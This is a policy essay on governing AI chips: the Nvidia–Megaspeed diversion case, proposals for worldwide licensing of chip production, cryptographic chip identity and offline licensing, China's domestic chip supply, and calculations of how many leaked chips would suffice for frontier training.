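Nvidia earns as much from a chip that ends up in Shanghai as from one that stays in Malaysia, so it has a conflict of interest similar to that of auditors, whose clients pay them. Megaspeed's purchases were a small share of Nvidia's total revenue, so Nvidia as a whole had good reason to protect its reputation rather than those sales. But losing Megaspeed, their largest customer, would have mattered a great deal to Nvidia's sales staff in Southeast Asia.

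Nvidia's financial interest in its partners is growing. In July 2026 it announced a scheme under which it supports some cloud companies' credit and takes a share of their rental income, as well as selling them chips (Zawya's *NVIDIA unlocks AI compute at scale*). The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds* describes the scale of its support for such companies. The July scheme came too late to explain Megaspeed's approval in 2023, but it makes cutting off a partner more expensive, because Nvidia could lose rental income as well as future sales and might have to cover some of the partner's debts.

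Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed long before the government blacklisted the company, which suggests that a seller can act against a valuable customer. But Nvidia acted after the Commerce Department had asked for its records, so the case is weak evidence of what it would have done without government pressure. Nvidia has since set up a committee to oversee export controls.

Whether Nvidia's vetting failed depends largely on what happened to the chips. If Megaspeed only rented them out lawfully, critics should blame the rules rather than Nvidia's vetting. If Megaspeed shipped tens of thousands of them to China, Nvidia missed one of the largest known diversions. Even then, estimating how often its vetting fails would require knowing how many partners it has approved and how many have obeyed the rules.

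A reliable inventory would help. Megaspeed said in November that a US law firm would count all its chips and review its compliance. Because the firm works for Megaspeed, investigators will want to check the count themselves, ideally by matching serial numbers to sales records. Bloomberg used a serial number to trace one of the Shanghai racks to its manufacturer, Gigabyte, but Gigabyte would not say who had bought it.

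## Proposals to license chip production worldwide

With a complete worldwide register of AI chips, investigators would have known who bought the Gigabyte rack in Shanghai. Several researchers propose building one, starting at the factory. In the strictest version, nobody may make an advanced AI chip without an authority's permission, and inspectors track every chip from the factory to a data centre known to the authority.

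If worldwide licensing worked, outsiders could be confident that nobody was secretly training a forbidden model, because every large group of AI chips would be on the register and inspectors would monitor them all. US export rules can't provide that confidence, because they don't limit how many chips the world makes.

### The draft agreement on superintelligence

The most detailed proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley. They want to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, which they define as AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until it is safe to do so. A coalition of states led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU threshold,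 and monitor those above 10^22 FLOP.

Under Article VI of the draft, a technical body would coordinate the monitoring of chip production, covering memory production, processor fabrication, testing, packaging and assembly. A factory would have to stop making AI chips if monitoring there was not feasible or not yet in place. It could therefore make AI chips only while the technical body accepted the monitoring there, which has the same effect as a licence, though the draft does not call it one.

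The rules on sales depend on what the seller is offering and to whom:

| Item | Buyer in a member country | Buyer elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Approval presumed, with tracking | Refusal presumed |
| Equipment for making AI chips | Needs consensus of the Executive Council | Refusal presumed |
| Other advanced chips | No restriction | Needs authorisation and tracking |

The Executive Council, which runs the agreement, would initially consist of the United States and China. The draft is stricter about equipment than about chips because an AI chip is typically useful for only a few years, while a factory can produce new ones for much longer. Scher and colleagues worry that a country could join, build up a chip industry and then leave.

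For the same reason, the council could limit the number of AI chips made each year, while allowing for replacement of old chips and modest growth. For example, maintaining a stock of 20 million H100 equivalents would require making 4 million a year if each chip lasted five years. Even if the number of chips stayed the same, total computing power would grow if each new chip were twice as fast as the one it replaced. The draft partly addresses this by also restricting research on faster or more efficient AI chips.

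A complete ban on new AI chips would be simpler to monitor. Scher and colleagues rejected it because it would stop people from using new chips for harmless purposes, such as running existing models.

### The "Pause Button" and its models

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes explicit production licences as part of a system called the "Compute Pause Button". Chip-producing countries would agree on quotas, perhaps through an alliance of producers, and each country would divide its quota among its own manufacturers. A national regulator would license the manufacturers and could fine them, suspend them or cut them off from essential tools and materials.

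The proposal models its quotas on those of the US Drug Enforcement Administration, which it describes as setting yearly production limits for controlled drugs based on projected legitimate use. This model works less well for chips because health authorities can estimate how many patients will need a painkiller, but no one has a comparable estimate of how much computing power people legitimately need. A chip quota would therefore mostly reflect a political decision about how fast AI should develop.

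The inspections would follow good manufacturing practice, the system under which medicines regulators audit factories for hygiene, calibrated equipment and proper documentation, mainly to protect patients from badly made drugs. Documentation would matter most for chips, because inspectors would be more concerned with whether a factory had made more chips than it reported. Manufacturers would record every batch of wafers, the silicon discs on which they make chips, in a digital ledger. National regulators and international teams would compare the ledger with factory output and shipping data.

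### Who would control what

Two papers from 2026 examine whether such systems could work. Koopmanschap and Barten assess measures from eight proposals, and Barnett asks in *The Closing Window* how governments might lose the ability to restrain AI. Neither paper proposes its own licensing system, and both rely largely on the regime in the MIRI draft.

| | Who permits production | What they count | Who inspects | What happens to non-members |
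|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | The technical body accepts or rejects monitoring at each factory | AI chips, from fabrication to disposal | Member states, coordinated by the technical body | Members presume refusal of AI chips and chipmaking equipment |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | National regulators, within agreed quotas | Wafer batches and finished chips | National regulators with international teams | Export controls and limits for each buyer |
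| Koopmanschap and Barten | No named authority, but untracked factories must stop | Every new AI chip until installation | Not specified for factories | Members presume refusal of chips and equipment |
| Barnett | National governments | New chips going to monitored data centres | States verify one another | Diplomatic or economic pressure, or the threat of force |

Even among proposals this ambitious, few limit chip production. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed, only the MIRI draft and the Pause Button paper do.

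Koopmanschap and Barten think tracking new chips would remain workable even if dangerous models came to need much less computing power, because inspectors would follow each chip individually. They expect the search for hidden data centres to fail much sooner. If tracking failed, governments could halt production, since only a handful of factories are involved. But they considered only technical feasibility, not legal, commercial or sovereignty problems.

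Barnett also thinks new chips are considerably easier to track than chips already sold. He warns that governments expecting a ban might stockpile chips before it starts. A production limit that took years to negotiate would give them plenty of time to do this.

The agreement among these four papers is weaker evidence than it seems, because their authors overlap. Barnett co-wrote the MIRI draft, and Koopmanschap co-wrote the Pause Button paper.

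### From wafer to data centre

This example combines the factory records in the Pause Button paper with the transfer rules in the MIRI draft. A foundry receives an order for 1,000 wafers of a large AI processor. A standard 300 mm wafer holds about 64 dies of 800 mm², so the order could produce up to 64,000 processors.

1. Permission. The national regulator confirms that the order fits within the foundry's quota, and the technical body has already accepted the monitoring there.
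2. Fabrication. The foundry records each batch of wafers in the ledger. Inspectors compare the entries with the factory's own production data.
3. Testing. Suppose 70% of the dies work. The foundry has to account for 44,800 good dies and 19,200 rejects. If just 1% of the rejects disappear, 192 dies are missing, and some may be good enough to use.
4. Packaging. If each processor needs six stacks of high-bandwidth memory, the packager should use 268,800 stacks. Inspectors can compare this with the memory maker's deliveries. A packager that has used many more stacks than its reported output requires may have made unrecorded chips.
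5. Registration. Each finished chip gets a unique identity, which goes into the register with its specifications and first owner.
6. Transport. The seller's government gives at least 14 days' notice of the shipment. The technical body has to approve it, and inspectors may watch the transfer.
7. Installation. The chips go to a declared data centre that inspectors can reach quickly. The country updates its register at least every 90 days with the location, type and quantity of its chips, and inspectors monitor how the owner uses them.
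8. Disposal. The MIRI draft treats a broken AI chip as a working one until inspectors have overseen its destruction.

A printer of euro notes must reconcile its sheets in much the same way, but its supervisors stop tracking a note once a central bank issues it. Under the chip proposal, the authority tracks each chip for as long as it exists. It approves the factory, each shipment and, in effect, each data centre, so its workload grows with the number of chips as well as the number of suppliers.

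The MIRI draft requires a declared facility only for clusters with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at half their peak 8-bit speed, 16 H100s would reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10^24. The exemption for smaller clusters spares hobbyists and most small companies, but someone could gather chips from many exempt owners. The draft asks governments to make reasonable efforts to detect this.

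Inspectors would have a harder job than their predecessors in arms control, because they could not judge a chip's capabilities by weighing the lorry that carries it. Missiles are large and easy to recognise, so inspectors under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles could weigh and sometimes X-ray vehicles leaving a former missile factory.

### How a chip could identify itself

Cryptography could let a chip prove its identity from a distance, which a serial number cannot do.

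The chip would hold a private key, a secret number unique to it, and the register would hold the matching public key. An inspector would send the chip a random number, and the chip would return a digital signature that only its private key can produce. Anyone with the public key could check the signature. The inspector would use a new random number each time, so an old signature could not be reused.

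This proves which key is responding, but not how the chip is working. Signed firmware helps show how it is working. Firmware is the built-in software that controls a chip, and the chip can refuse to start if the firmware lacks an approved signature. The chip can then attest to its own firmware and settings. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that some versions of these features are already common because they protect against hackers.

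An attestation could also include a rough location. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a method in which servers around the world measure how quickly a chip replies. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds must be less than 1,500 km away:

300,000 km per second × 0.010 seconds ÷ 2 = 1,500 km

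Shanghai is about 3,800 km from Singapore, so a chip in Shanghai would need at least 25 milliseconds to respond to a server in Singapore. The method could have helped Nvidia check whether Megaspeed's chips were still in Malaysia, although it can't identify a particular building. It works only while the private key stays secret, because anyone who extracted the key could respond from somewhere else.

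### Offline licensing

A register records who owns a chip, but the owner can keep using the chip after breaking the rules. Offline licensing would make the chip depend on renewed permission. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, describe it as one option for a future in which the risks justify such a system. In the version that Al Ramiah and colleagues propose, it would work roughly as follows:

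1. The authority signs a licence that allows a chip to perform a certain number of operations.
2. The chip checks the signature and adds that number to its allowance.
3. A counter reduces the allowance as the chip works.
4. When the allowance runs out, the chip stops or slows down sharply until it receives another licence.

The owner can load the licence from a storage device, so the chip never needs an internet connection. Intel already sells server processors with features that customers can activate later in a similar way.

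Limits on individual chips would not limit a whole training run. If the authority gave each of 10,000 H100s a month's allowance, the owner could combine them to reach the EU threshold without any chip exceeding its limit. The authority would therefore also need to know how many licensed chips each developer controls, including rented ones. Cloud companies would still need to make know-your-customer checks under offline licensing.

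### How far to trust the hardware

These mechanisms would need little space on a chip. Ansari describes a design with 10,000 small licence-checking circuits, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together they would use at most 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100.

Making them secure is much harder, because the chip's owner may have the machine for years and may be a government. Estimates of the time needed vary with the level of security. Al Ramiah and colleagues think a firmware version of offline licensing could be ready within a year, but they rate its resistance to tampering as low. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop built-in meters that count a chip's operations, and then four more years before enough chips have them. A treaty signed today might therefore lack that protection for five and a half to eight years.

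Even a well-protected chip may not satisfy both sides of a treaty. China and the United States would each have reason to worry that the other's chips had hidden functions. Inspectors could scan a chip and compare it with its published design, but Baker and colleagues say this comparison still needs research. They expect that states will be able to get around both built-in features and external monitoring devices until researchers make substantial progress.

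Hardware can currently provide useful evidence about a cooperative owner, such as a cloud company that wants to show it still has its chips, but it isn't strong enough to be the only evidence about a hostile state. Scher and Thiergart say inspectors could start visiting data centres and counting chips immediately, if governments let them in. Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews don't need new technology either, although Baker and colleagues consider their effectiveness unclear. A production regime that began in the next few years would depend mostly on people, though better chips might later reduce the number of inspection visits.

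### Secret factories and Chinese production

Worldwide licensing assumes that nobody can secretly build a factory for advanced AI chips, and that no rival can openly build its own supply chain outside the system.

The first claim is convincing. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that factories for leading AI chips are too large and complex to run covertly today, and that this will probably remain true for some years. Barnett adds that a new manufacturing method could change this, but that such methods have historically taken decades to mature.

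The second claim is already false. Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, according to the research firm IDC, cited in Baptista and Pan, *Nvidias China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*. Huawei and the four next-largest Chinese suppliers had 47% of the market, or about 940,000 chips. All Chinese suppliers had about 41% in 2025, according to The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*.

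These figures exaggerate China's independence in two ways. They count chips rather than computing power, and the best Chinese chips are slower than Nvidia's. They also group the chips by seller rather than by manufacturer, and Huawei has used dies from TSMC in the past.

But China doesn't need to match Nvidia to undermine a worldwide limit. If a tenth of Huawei's shipments from the last quarter of 2025 (132,000 H100 equivalents by Voronoi's count) ran together at 40% of their peak speed, they would reach the MIRI draft's 10^24 FLOP limit in a little over two days:

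10^24 ÷ (13,200 × 0.4 × 10^15) = 1.9 × 10^5 seconds, or 53 hours

Huawei's production of AI chips is growing but still falls short of demand. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) reports that Huawei aimed to make about 750,000 of its Ascend 950PR chips in 2026. SMIC, China's leading foundry, makes them without ASML's extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, so inspectors who tracked only those machines would miss SMIC's factories. SMIC gets far fewer working dies from each wafer than TSMC, but plans to increase its advanced production fivefold over two years. Huawei is also adding two factories whose ownership is unclear.

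For now, SMIC's capacity is a severe limit. Fifteen Chinese chipmakers are competing for it, according to *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026). SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, described an industry view that a severe capacity shortage in 2027 will last until at least mid-2028, according to *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Global Times, 2026). The same article, from Chinese state media, quotes industry observers who consider the move to domestic chips irreversible whatever the US does.

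Memory may be the tighter constraint. The US bars the three established makers of high-bandwidth memory from selling it to China, and no Chinese company can yet produce it in volume, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026). Huawei nevertheless ships chips with memory it designed, and doesn't disclose which company manufactures that memory. Inspectors would have to find the manufacturer before they could reconcile memory stacks with finished chips in China.

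A production licence run only by the US and its allies would therefore cover most of the world's AI chips but leave out a large and growing producer. It might also help that producer. The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia* reports that Huawei is exploring markets such as Malaysia and Egypt. Countries that could buy from Huawei would have less reason to join a scheme whose main penalty is losing access to Western chips.

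Scher and colleagues acknowledge China's emerging supply chain and make China a founding member, but China would probably find their terms hard to accept. Chinese chipmakers are behind, and the restrictions on chip research would make it hard for them to catch up. Because equipment sales need consensus, the US could also veto China's purchases of foreign machines. To agree, China would have to consider superintelligence dangerous enough to give up its chance of matching TSMC. Scher and colleagues accept that neither the US nor China is currently willing to sign.

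### Barriers to new producers

A licensing system can keep out new companies because compliance has fixed costs. Suppose that secure hardware, audits and record-keeping cost a chip designer $50 million a year. That is $50 a chip for a company selling a million chips, but $5,000 a chip for one selling 10,000.

Goodell (2026) raises a similar concern about digital payments in *Digital currency hardware wallets and the essence of money*. He argues that requiring certified devices would have many drawbacks and less certain benefits than its supporters claim, and would give third parties control over something that users should control themselves. A data centre processor is a very different product from a digital wallet, but its owner would also depend on whoever certifies it and issues its licences.

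Supporters can reply that the rules would affect very few products. O'Gara and colleagues cite a figure that data centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023. A new foundry also costs so much that a licence would add little to the barrier to entry. These are good answers for foundries and makers of car or phone chips, but they don't help a start-up that designs AI processors. Regulators could reduce its costs by publishing a free, approved design for the security features. Al Ramiah and colleagues favour open designs for the hardware that enforces limits, though mainly so that all sides can trust it. Under the MIRI draft, however, a start-up with a much more efficient AI chip might not be allowed to develop it.

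### Capture by the licence holders

Established producers could profit from the limits. If a quota of one million chips a year pushed up the price by $10,000 each, the licence holders would earn an extra $10 billion a year without making more chips. They would have good reason to lobby against new licences and larger quotas. OPEC, one of the models in the Pause Button paper, illustrates this risk because its oil-exporting members coordinate production partly for economic reasons. Regulators would also need engineers who understand chip factories, and most of those engineers work for the companies the regulators would inspect.

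Governments could auction the quotas, so that most of the extra profit went to the public. They could also reserve a share for new firms and let inspectors from other countries check the national regulator's work. The Pause Button paper already proposes international inspectors, but it lets each country decide how to divide its quota among its manufacturers. A government with one national champion might give the whole quota to that company. An auction would not remove the incentive to lobby for fewer licences, since a company that had already bought its quota would still benefit from scarcity.

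### Concentrated state power

Whoever controls chip licences could use them against political opponents, independent researchers or smaller countries. The MIRI draft would allow the Executive Council to disable chips remotely if it could not verify that their owners were following the rules. The draft also provides for tracking both chips and researchers.

Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse these powers but think the present course is more dangerous. Without an agreement, they expect a private company to build superintelligence, which could leave one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology in the world. They point out that governments already inspect nuclear sites and restrict some nuclear research. They suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and shared international control as safeguards.

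How convincing this argument is depends on how soon one expects superintelligence. People who expect it within a few years may well see a treaty body with limited powers as the smaller danger. People who think it is decades away, or will never arrive, would compare the treaty with a world in which no international council can switch off a company's computers.

Baker and colleagues suggest that several parties should have to approve any enforcement action. This would work well for an order to shut down a data centre, because one government could not issue it alone. The safeguard is harder to apply to offline licensing, because a chip stops by default when its licence expires. If the United States and China both had to sign every renewal, either could shut down the other's chips by not signing. If one signature were enough, each could keep renewing its own licences whatever the other had found.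 Requiring signatures from a majority of a larger group would avoid both problems, but the two countries would then have to let other states decide whether their data centres could keep running.

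## Where the comparison with money and banking holds and where it fails

Proposals for worldwide licensing borrow from drug quotas, oil production and arms control, while proposals for customer checks usually borrow from banking. Egan and Heim, who took the idea of know-your-customer (KYC) checks from banks, also warn that such rules need enforcement. From 1972 to 1985, US regulators did not enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting duties, and compliance was low. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 led to a sharp increase in reports, although customers also became more evasive. Egan and Heim therefore want regulators of cloud companies to show they are willing to impose substantial penalties.

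*The Semiconductor Industry and Regulatory Compliance* (Kidd, Lee and Schneier, 2025) extends the comparison to chip companies. It argues that banks take their duties seriously because they expect massive fines, and that chip companies should audit their customers and their customers' customers. TD Bank's penalty is one of its examples, but an awkward one, because a fine in 2013 had not stopped the bank from leaving most of its transactions unmonitored.

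Alexander's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026) uses banking to answer a different objection. The essay defends Plan A, a proposal for the United States and China to keep track of all AI chips, against critics who call it a surveillance state. Alexander replies that his bank already has a record of where he bought a sandwich, and that US rules have required bank-style know-your-customer (KYC) checks for some chip sales since January 2026.

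Comparisons with banknotes are rarer. In a 2023 article quoted in *The problem with counterfeit people* (2023), the philosopher Daniel Dennett noted that societies had kept counterfeit money "merely in the nuisance category". He wanted similar protection against AI systems that pass for people. Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI* describes his remedy, a watermark like the pattern that protects most currencies. Dennett was writing about what AI systems produce, and neither he nor Egan and Heim compare chip suppliers with accredited banknote printers, so that comparison is analysis rather than an established argument.

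### The cases and the three claims

The table sets each case against the three claims that a supplier gate may support.

| Case | Genuine product | Permitted buyer | Permitted use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euro banknote printers | Well supported by inspections, stock counts and features on the note | Supported by a rule restricting customers | Hardly applies, because anyone may spend a note |
| Waterlow, 1925 | Real printer and plates, but no authority from the bank | Failed, because the printer accepted a forged order | Hardly applies |
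| Banks | Does not apply | Partly supported by checks on identity and ownership | Weakly supported by monitoring and reports |
| Auditors and rating agencies | Partly supported for accounts and debts, with large failures | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| US list of chip designers and packagers | Supported for a chip's speed | Left to export licences | Not covered |
| US remote access rule, November 2026 | Not covered | Partly supported by sellers' questions to data centres | Limits computing power for restricted companies, but not what others train |
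| Nvidia's partner scheme and Megaspeed | Not in doubt | In dispute, because Nvidia's count fell short of imports | Chinese companies could generally rent the chips lawfully |
| Worldwide production licence (proposed) | A register and a signed identity for each chip | Approval of each transfer | Inspectors at data centres |

For AI, the most important claim is usually that the use is permitted. Banks have to support this kind of claim and euro accreditation never has to, so the banks' weaker record is more relevant.

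### What carries over

Banknotes and AI chips both come from a small number of producers. Inspectors can visit all 11 printing works in the euro network, and they could probably visit every factory that makes leading AI chips. Alexander argues that these chip factories would be easier to regulate than makers of the anxiety drug Xanax, because there are fewer factories and larger companies own them. He guesses that Plan A would move the chip industry from about the 50th to the 95th percentile of US industries for regulatory annoyance. Scher and colleagues expect the monitoring to have little effect on other industries.

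Banknote printers and AI chipmakers both need expensive equipment that few companies sell, such as intaglio presses for notes and extreme ultraviolet lithography machines for chips. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) contrasts such equipment with software, which easily crosses borders and costs almost nothing to copy.

The output is traceable too, and chips could be more reliably traceable than banknotes. Waterlow's duplicate notes carried plausible serial numbers, and nothing on a note proves that the number belongs to it. A chip with a secret key can identify itself by signing a reply to an inspector. *Keep the Future Human* considers AI chips much more manageable than uranium because they can contain such security mechanisms. Ansari is more cautious because the designers of such systems generally do not try to protect them against sophisticated physical attacks.

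Finally, a supplier may want to keep its licence, and it makes the same calculation as an auditor. A chip designer that would gain $100 million from a forbidden sale, but lose $2 billion in business if BIS revoked its licence, has reason to refuse when the chance of exposure is above 5%. A large loss can therefore deter a supplier even when detection is fairly weak, provided that the threat is credible, which it would not be against TSMC. Kidd, Lee and Schneier add that BIS lacks the staff, technology and funding to enforce its rules fully, which lowers the chance of exposure for every supplier.

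### A genuine chip can do harm

An unauthorised banknote is itself the harm that accreditation exists to prevent, so the scheme succeeds if no such notes leave the printing works. An AI chip, by contrast, can be genuine, lawfully sold and properly registered, and still help to train a dangerous model. Most chips never will, so restrictions on them also affect a great deal of harmless work.

The World Economic Forum's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (2026) discusses tradable compute permits and states that "compute is not harm". A tonne of carbon dioxide has much the same effect on the climate whoever emits it, whereas the effect of 10^25 FLOP depends on the data, the training method and what people do with the result. The article therefore treats permits as one layer of regulation, alongside model testing and incident reporting.

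Banking is closer to AI in this respect. A bank can't tell whether a payment is good or bad without knowing who is making it and why, and it often doesn't know the reason.

### Many buyers and no one to confirm an order

Only a central bank orders its own banknotes, so a printer can always ask the bank whether an order is real. Waterlow's mistake was to ask through the customer instead of contacting the bank directly. A chip seller has no comparable authority to ask. It can confirm that a customer exists and wants the chips, but both would also be true of a front company.

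Five companies own most of the world's AI compute, and a seller can get to know customers of that size well. Smaller buyers are harder to vet, because a thorough check costs about the same for an order of 100 chips as for one of 10,000.

Barnett suggests limiting direct sales to small buyers and offering them cloud access instead. The chips would then stay in large data centres that governments can find, and chip makers would have only a few well-known customers, much as banknote printers do. But small companies would become more dependent on cloud companies, some of which compete with them in AI.

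### Few people can check a training run

A shopkeeper can check a banknote by feeling the paper and looking at the hologram, but a user of an AI model cannot tell from its answers how much compute went into it or whether an authority approved the training.

Even the data centre operator has to rely on indirect signs. Ansari cites software that used power consumption, network traffic and similar data to identify AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. But if only 10 of 1,000 jobs are training runs, and the software is right 95% of the time about both training runs and other jobs, it will flag nine or ten training runs and about 50 other jobs. Only about one flag in six will be correct.

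That example assumes an honest customer. According to Ansari, nobody has systematically tested the software against customers who disguise their work. Customers can also split a large job into smaller ones. According to one analysis that Ansari cites, a developer could theoretically disguise the training of BLOOM, which took 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP, as 58 jobs of 10^22 FLOP each. Congress made it a crime in itself to split cash deposits to evade reporting requirements, and a similar offence for compute might deter companies with something to lose.

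### A trained model can be copied

Copying a trained model requires only storage, whereas a counterfeiter needs paper, ink and press time for every extra note. Barnett puts the weights of the leading open models at around one terabyte, which takes a little over two hours to transfer at one gigabit per second. Training such a model may take 10,000 to 100,000 processors, but running it takes only a single cluster of a few processors.

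A licence for suppliers of training compute has no further effect on a model once someone has released its weights. To contain the model, an authority would have to control every small cluster that could run it. The nearest equivalent in banknote printing is the theft of a set of plates, but the thief would still need paper and ink.

An authority also cannot recall a model the way the Banco de Portugal recalled its 500-escudo notes. Training normally leaves many copies of the weights on different chips, and developers save more during training. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem, because a developer can delete every known copy and still be unable to prove to another country that none remain.

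Some of a model's abilities can spread even if its weights stay secret. In distillation, a smaller model learns from a larger one's output. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with about 3% of its training compute. A developer could train a large model under licence, never release it, and use it to produce a capable model that falls below the threshold.

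These differences strengthen the case for acting before a model is trained. Some failures of accreditation are tolerable because central banks can withdraw bad notes later, but there are far fewer ways to correct a mistake in controlling access to compute.

### Better algorithms lower the compute needed

Developers find better training methods and data every year, so they need less compute to reach a given level of capability. Scher and Thiergart illustrate this with an older estimate of a threefold improvement each year. At that rate, a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed about 1,000 two years later.

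Estimates from 2025 and 2026 vary widely on how fast the training compute needed for a given capability falls. Epoch AI's best guess is tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) found reductions between 2-fold and 400-fold, with a median of about 10, but described its method as quite unreliable. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* used the models that reached each capability level with the least compute. *The Price of Progress* (2025) used the falling price of running open models, which is only a rough guide to training. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) extrapolated from small training experiments.

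If the compute needed for a model falls r-fold each year, the time it takes to fall from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP is log(10) ÷ log(r) years:

| Source | Fall in compute needed each year | Time from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, as Epoch AI converts it | 2.2-fold | 2.9 years |
| *The Price of Progress* | 3-fold | 2.1 years |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, median | 10-fold | 1 year |
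| Epoch AI, best guess | 10-fold | 1 year |
| MIRI | 60-fold | 7 months |

A customer with 758 H100s, just over the US limit on remote access, needs 382 days to perform 10^25 FLOP. If Epoch AI's best guess is right, a year from now that customer will be able to train a model that is ten times too large for it today.

The improvement may help small clusters less than these figures suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to two changes whose benefits grow with scale. One was the move to the transformer, the design behind current language models. In its experiments, a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If this pattern holds, someone with a few hidden chips gains less from new methods than a large laboratory does. But the experiments stopped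 at 10^18 FLOP, far less than current models are trained with, and did not cover gains from better data.

Meanwhile, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that the compute used to train frontier language models has increased fivefold each year since 2020. A regulator concerned with the most advanced models should therefore raise the threshold, and one proposal that Ansari cites would raise the EU's to 10^26 FLOP. But if the concern is a particular ability, such as help with biological weapons, the regulator should lower the threshold each year, and will soon be questioning universities and ordinary businesses.

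Central banks also face improving technology. As colour printers get better, they issue new notes that are harder to counterfeit. A chip authority cannot make chips already in use less capable unless they were built with something like offline licensing.

### Suppliers that train their own models

Several suppliers of AI compute want it for their own use, whereas banknote printers have no use for the notes they print except to deliver them. Google designs AI chips, runs data centres, rents computing power to other companies and trains its own models. Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had between 1 million and 2.5 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025. The range is wide partly because outsiders don't know how Google divides its chips between the laboratory and its customers.

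A licensed supplier that also develops AI would have to check itself. It could also use customer vetting to learn about its competitors' plans, or as a pretext for turning them away. *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* argues that non-proliferation of AI only benefits incumbents. The paper discusses licences for developers, but its argument is at least as strong when the licensed supplier is also a developer.

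Checks further up the supply chain would help, because Google depends on outside companies to make and package its chips. Those companies' records could show how many chips Google received, but not what it trained with them.

### How much leakage a chip gate can tolerate

Suppose 2% of 10 million H100-class chips escape control, so that 200,000 are loose. If one group used them all together at 40% of their peak speed, it would reach 10^26 FLOP in about 15 days:

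200,000 × 0.4 × 10^15 = 8 × 10^19 FLOP per second

10^26 ÷ (8 × 10^19) = 1.25 × 10^6 seconds, or 14.5 days

Ten million chips is a low figure. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* counted more than 15 million H100 equivalents sold, and the total had reached about 20 million by the end of 2025. A 2% leak is not especially pessimistic either, since Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggling into China, 660,000 H100 equivalents, is about 3% of 20 million. The chips also would not lose their value quickly, because previous generations have stayed in use for frontier training for roughly four years, according to the Institute for Progress.

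The least realistic assumption is that one group has all the chips in one place. Smugglers sell to many buyers, who may not want to combine their purchases. A single site would also be easy to spot. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that 15 million H100 equivalents need over 10 gigawatts, so 200,000 would need at least 130 megawatts. One satellite-image classifier found every data centre in its sample that was larger than 10 megawatts.

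The group could spread the chips over smaller sites, but the chips would then exchange results more slowly. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents, and that one project synchronised its sites only once every 38 minutes. According to Alexander, the largest successful run of this kind reached only about 0.1% of the scale of a frontier model.

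| H100s used together | Share of peak speed | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 40% | 14.5 days |
| 200,000 | 10% | 58 days |
| 20,000 | 40% | 145 days |
| 1,000 | 40% | 7.9 years |

Poor connections between chips would not be enough to keep the gate effective, since 200,000 chips at a quarter of the assumed efficiency would still finish training in two months. Spreading the chips among many owners would help far more.

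The calculation also leaves out the skilled staff and data the group would need, and any failed attempts. But training with 8-bit numbers could halve the time, and better algorithms would reduce the compute needed for the same capability.

A counterfeit note causes a direct loss of no more than its face value. Artur Reis put 209,718 unauthorised notes into circulation, equal to 35% of the bank's own issue of that note, and the courts could still calculate the loss to the nearest pound. The fraud also damaged confidence in the Portuguese state, so the total harm can exceed face value. But the direct loss grows in proportion to the number of notes, and a central bank can tolerate a few counterfeits in every million.

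Chips that escape licensing controls differ from money because the total that escapes matters less than the number one group can combine. A thousand chips in separate hands can do almost nothing towards training a frontier model, but 200,000 together could produce one that people then copy without limit.

### The case for partial gates

This is also the best argument for licensing suppliers even if some chips escape the controls. Licensing is still useful if it keeps those chips scattered or makes them slow and expensive to gather.

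Ansari applies similar reasoning to security features on chips. To deter companies and criminal groups, the features only have to make evading the controls cost more than complying. A government with a specialist laboratory can defeat almost any feature on one chip, but modifying thousands of chips individually would probably be too expensive, and inspectors might find traces of the changes.

Repeated evasion also increases the risk of discovery. If smugglers move 200,000 chips in 200 shipments, each with an independent 2% chance of discovery, the chance that they will all get through is under 2%:

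0.98^200 = 0.018

Assuming that shipments are independent overstates the chance of discovery, because a method that works once may keep working. Still, a gate that misses 98% of individual shipments may well reveal that a large operation exists.

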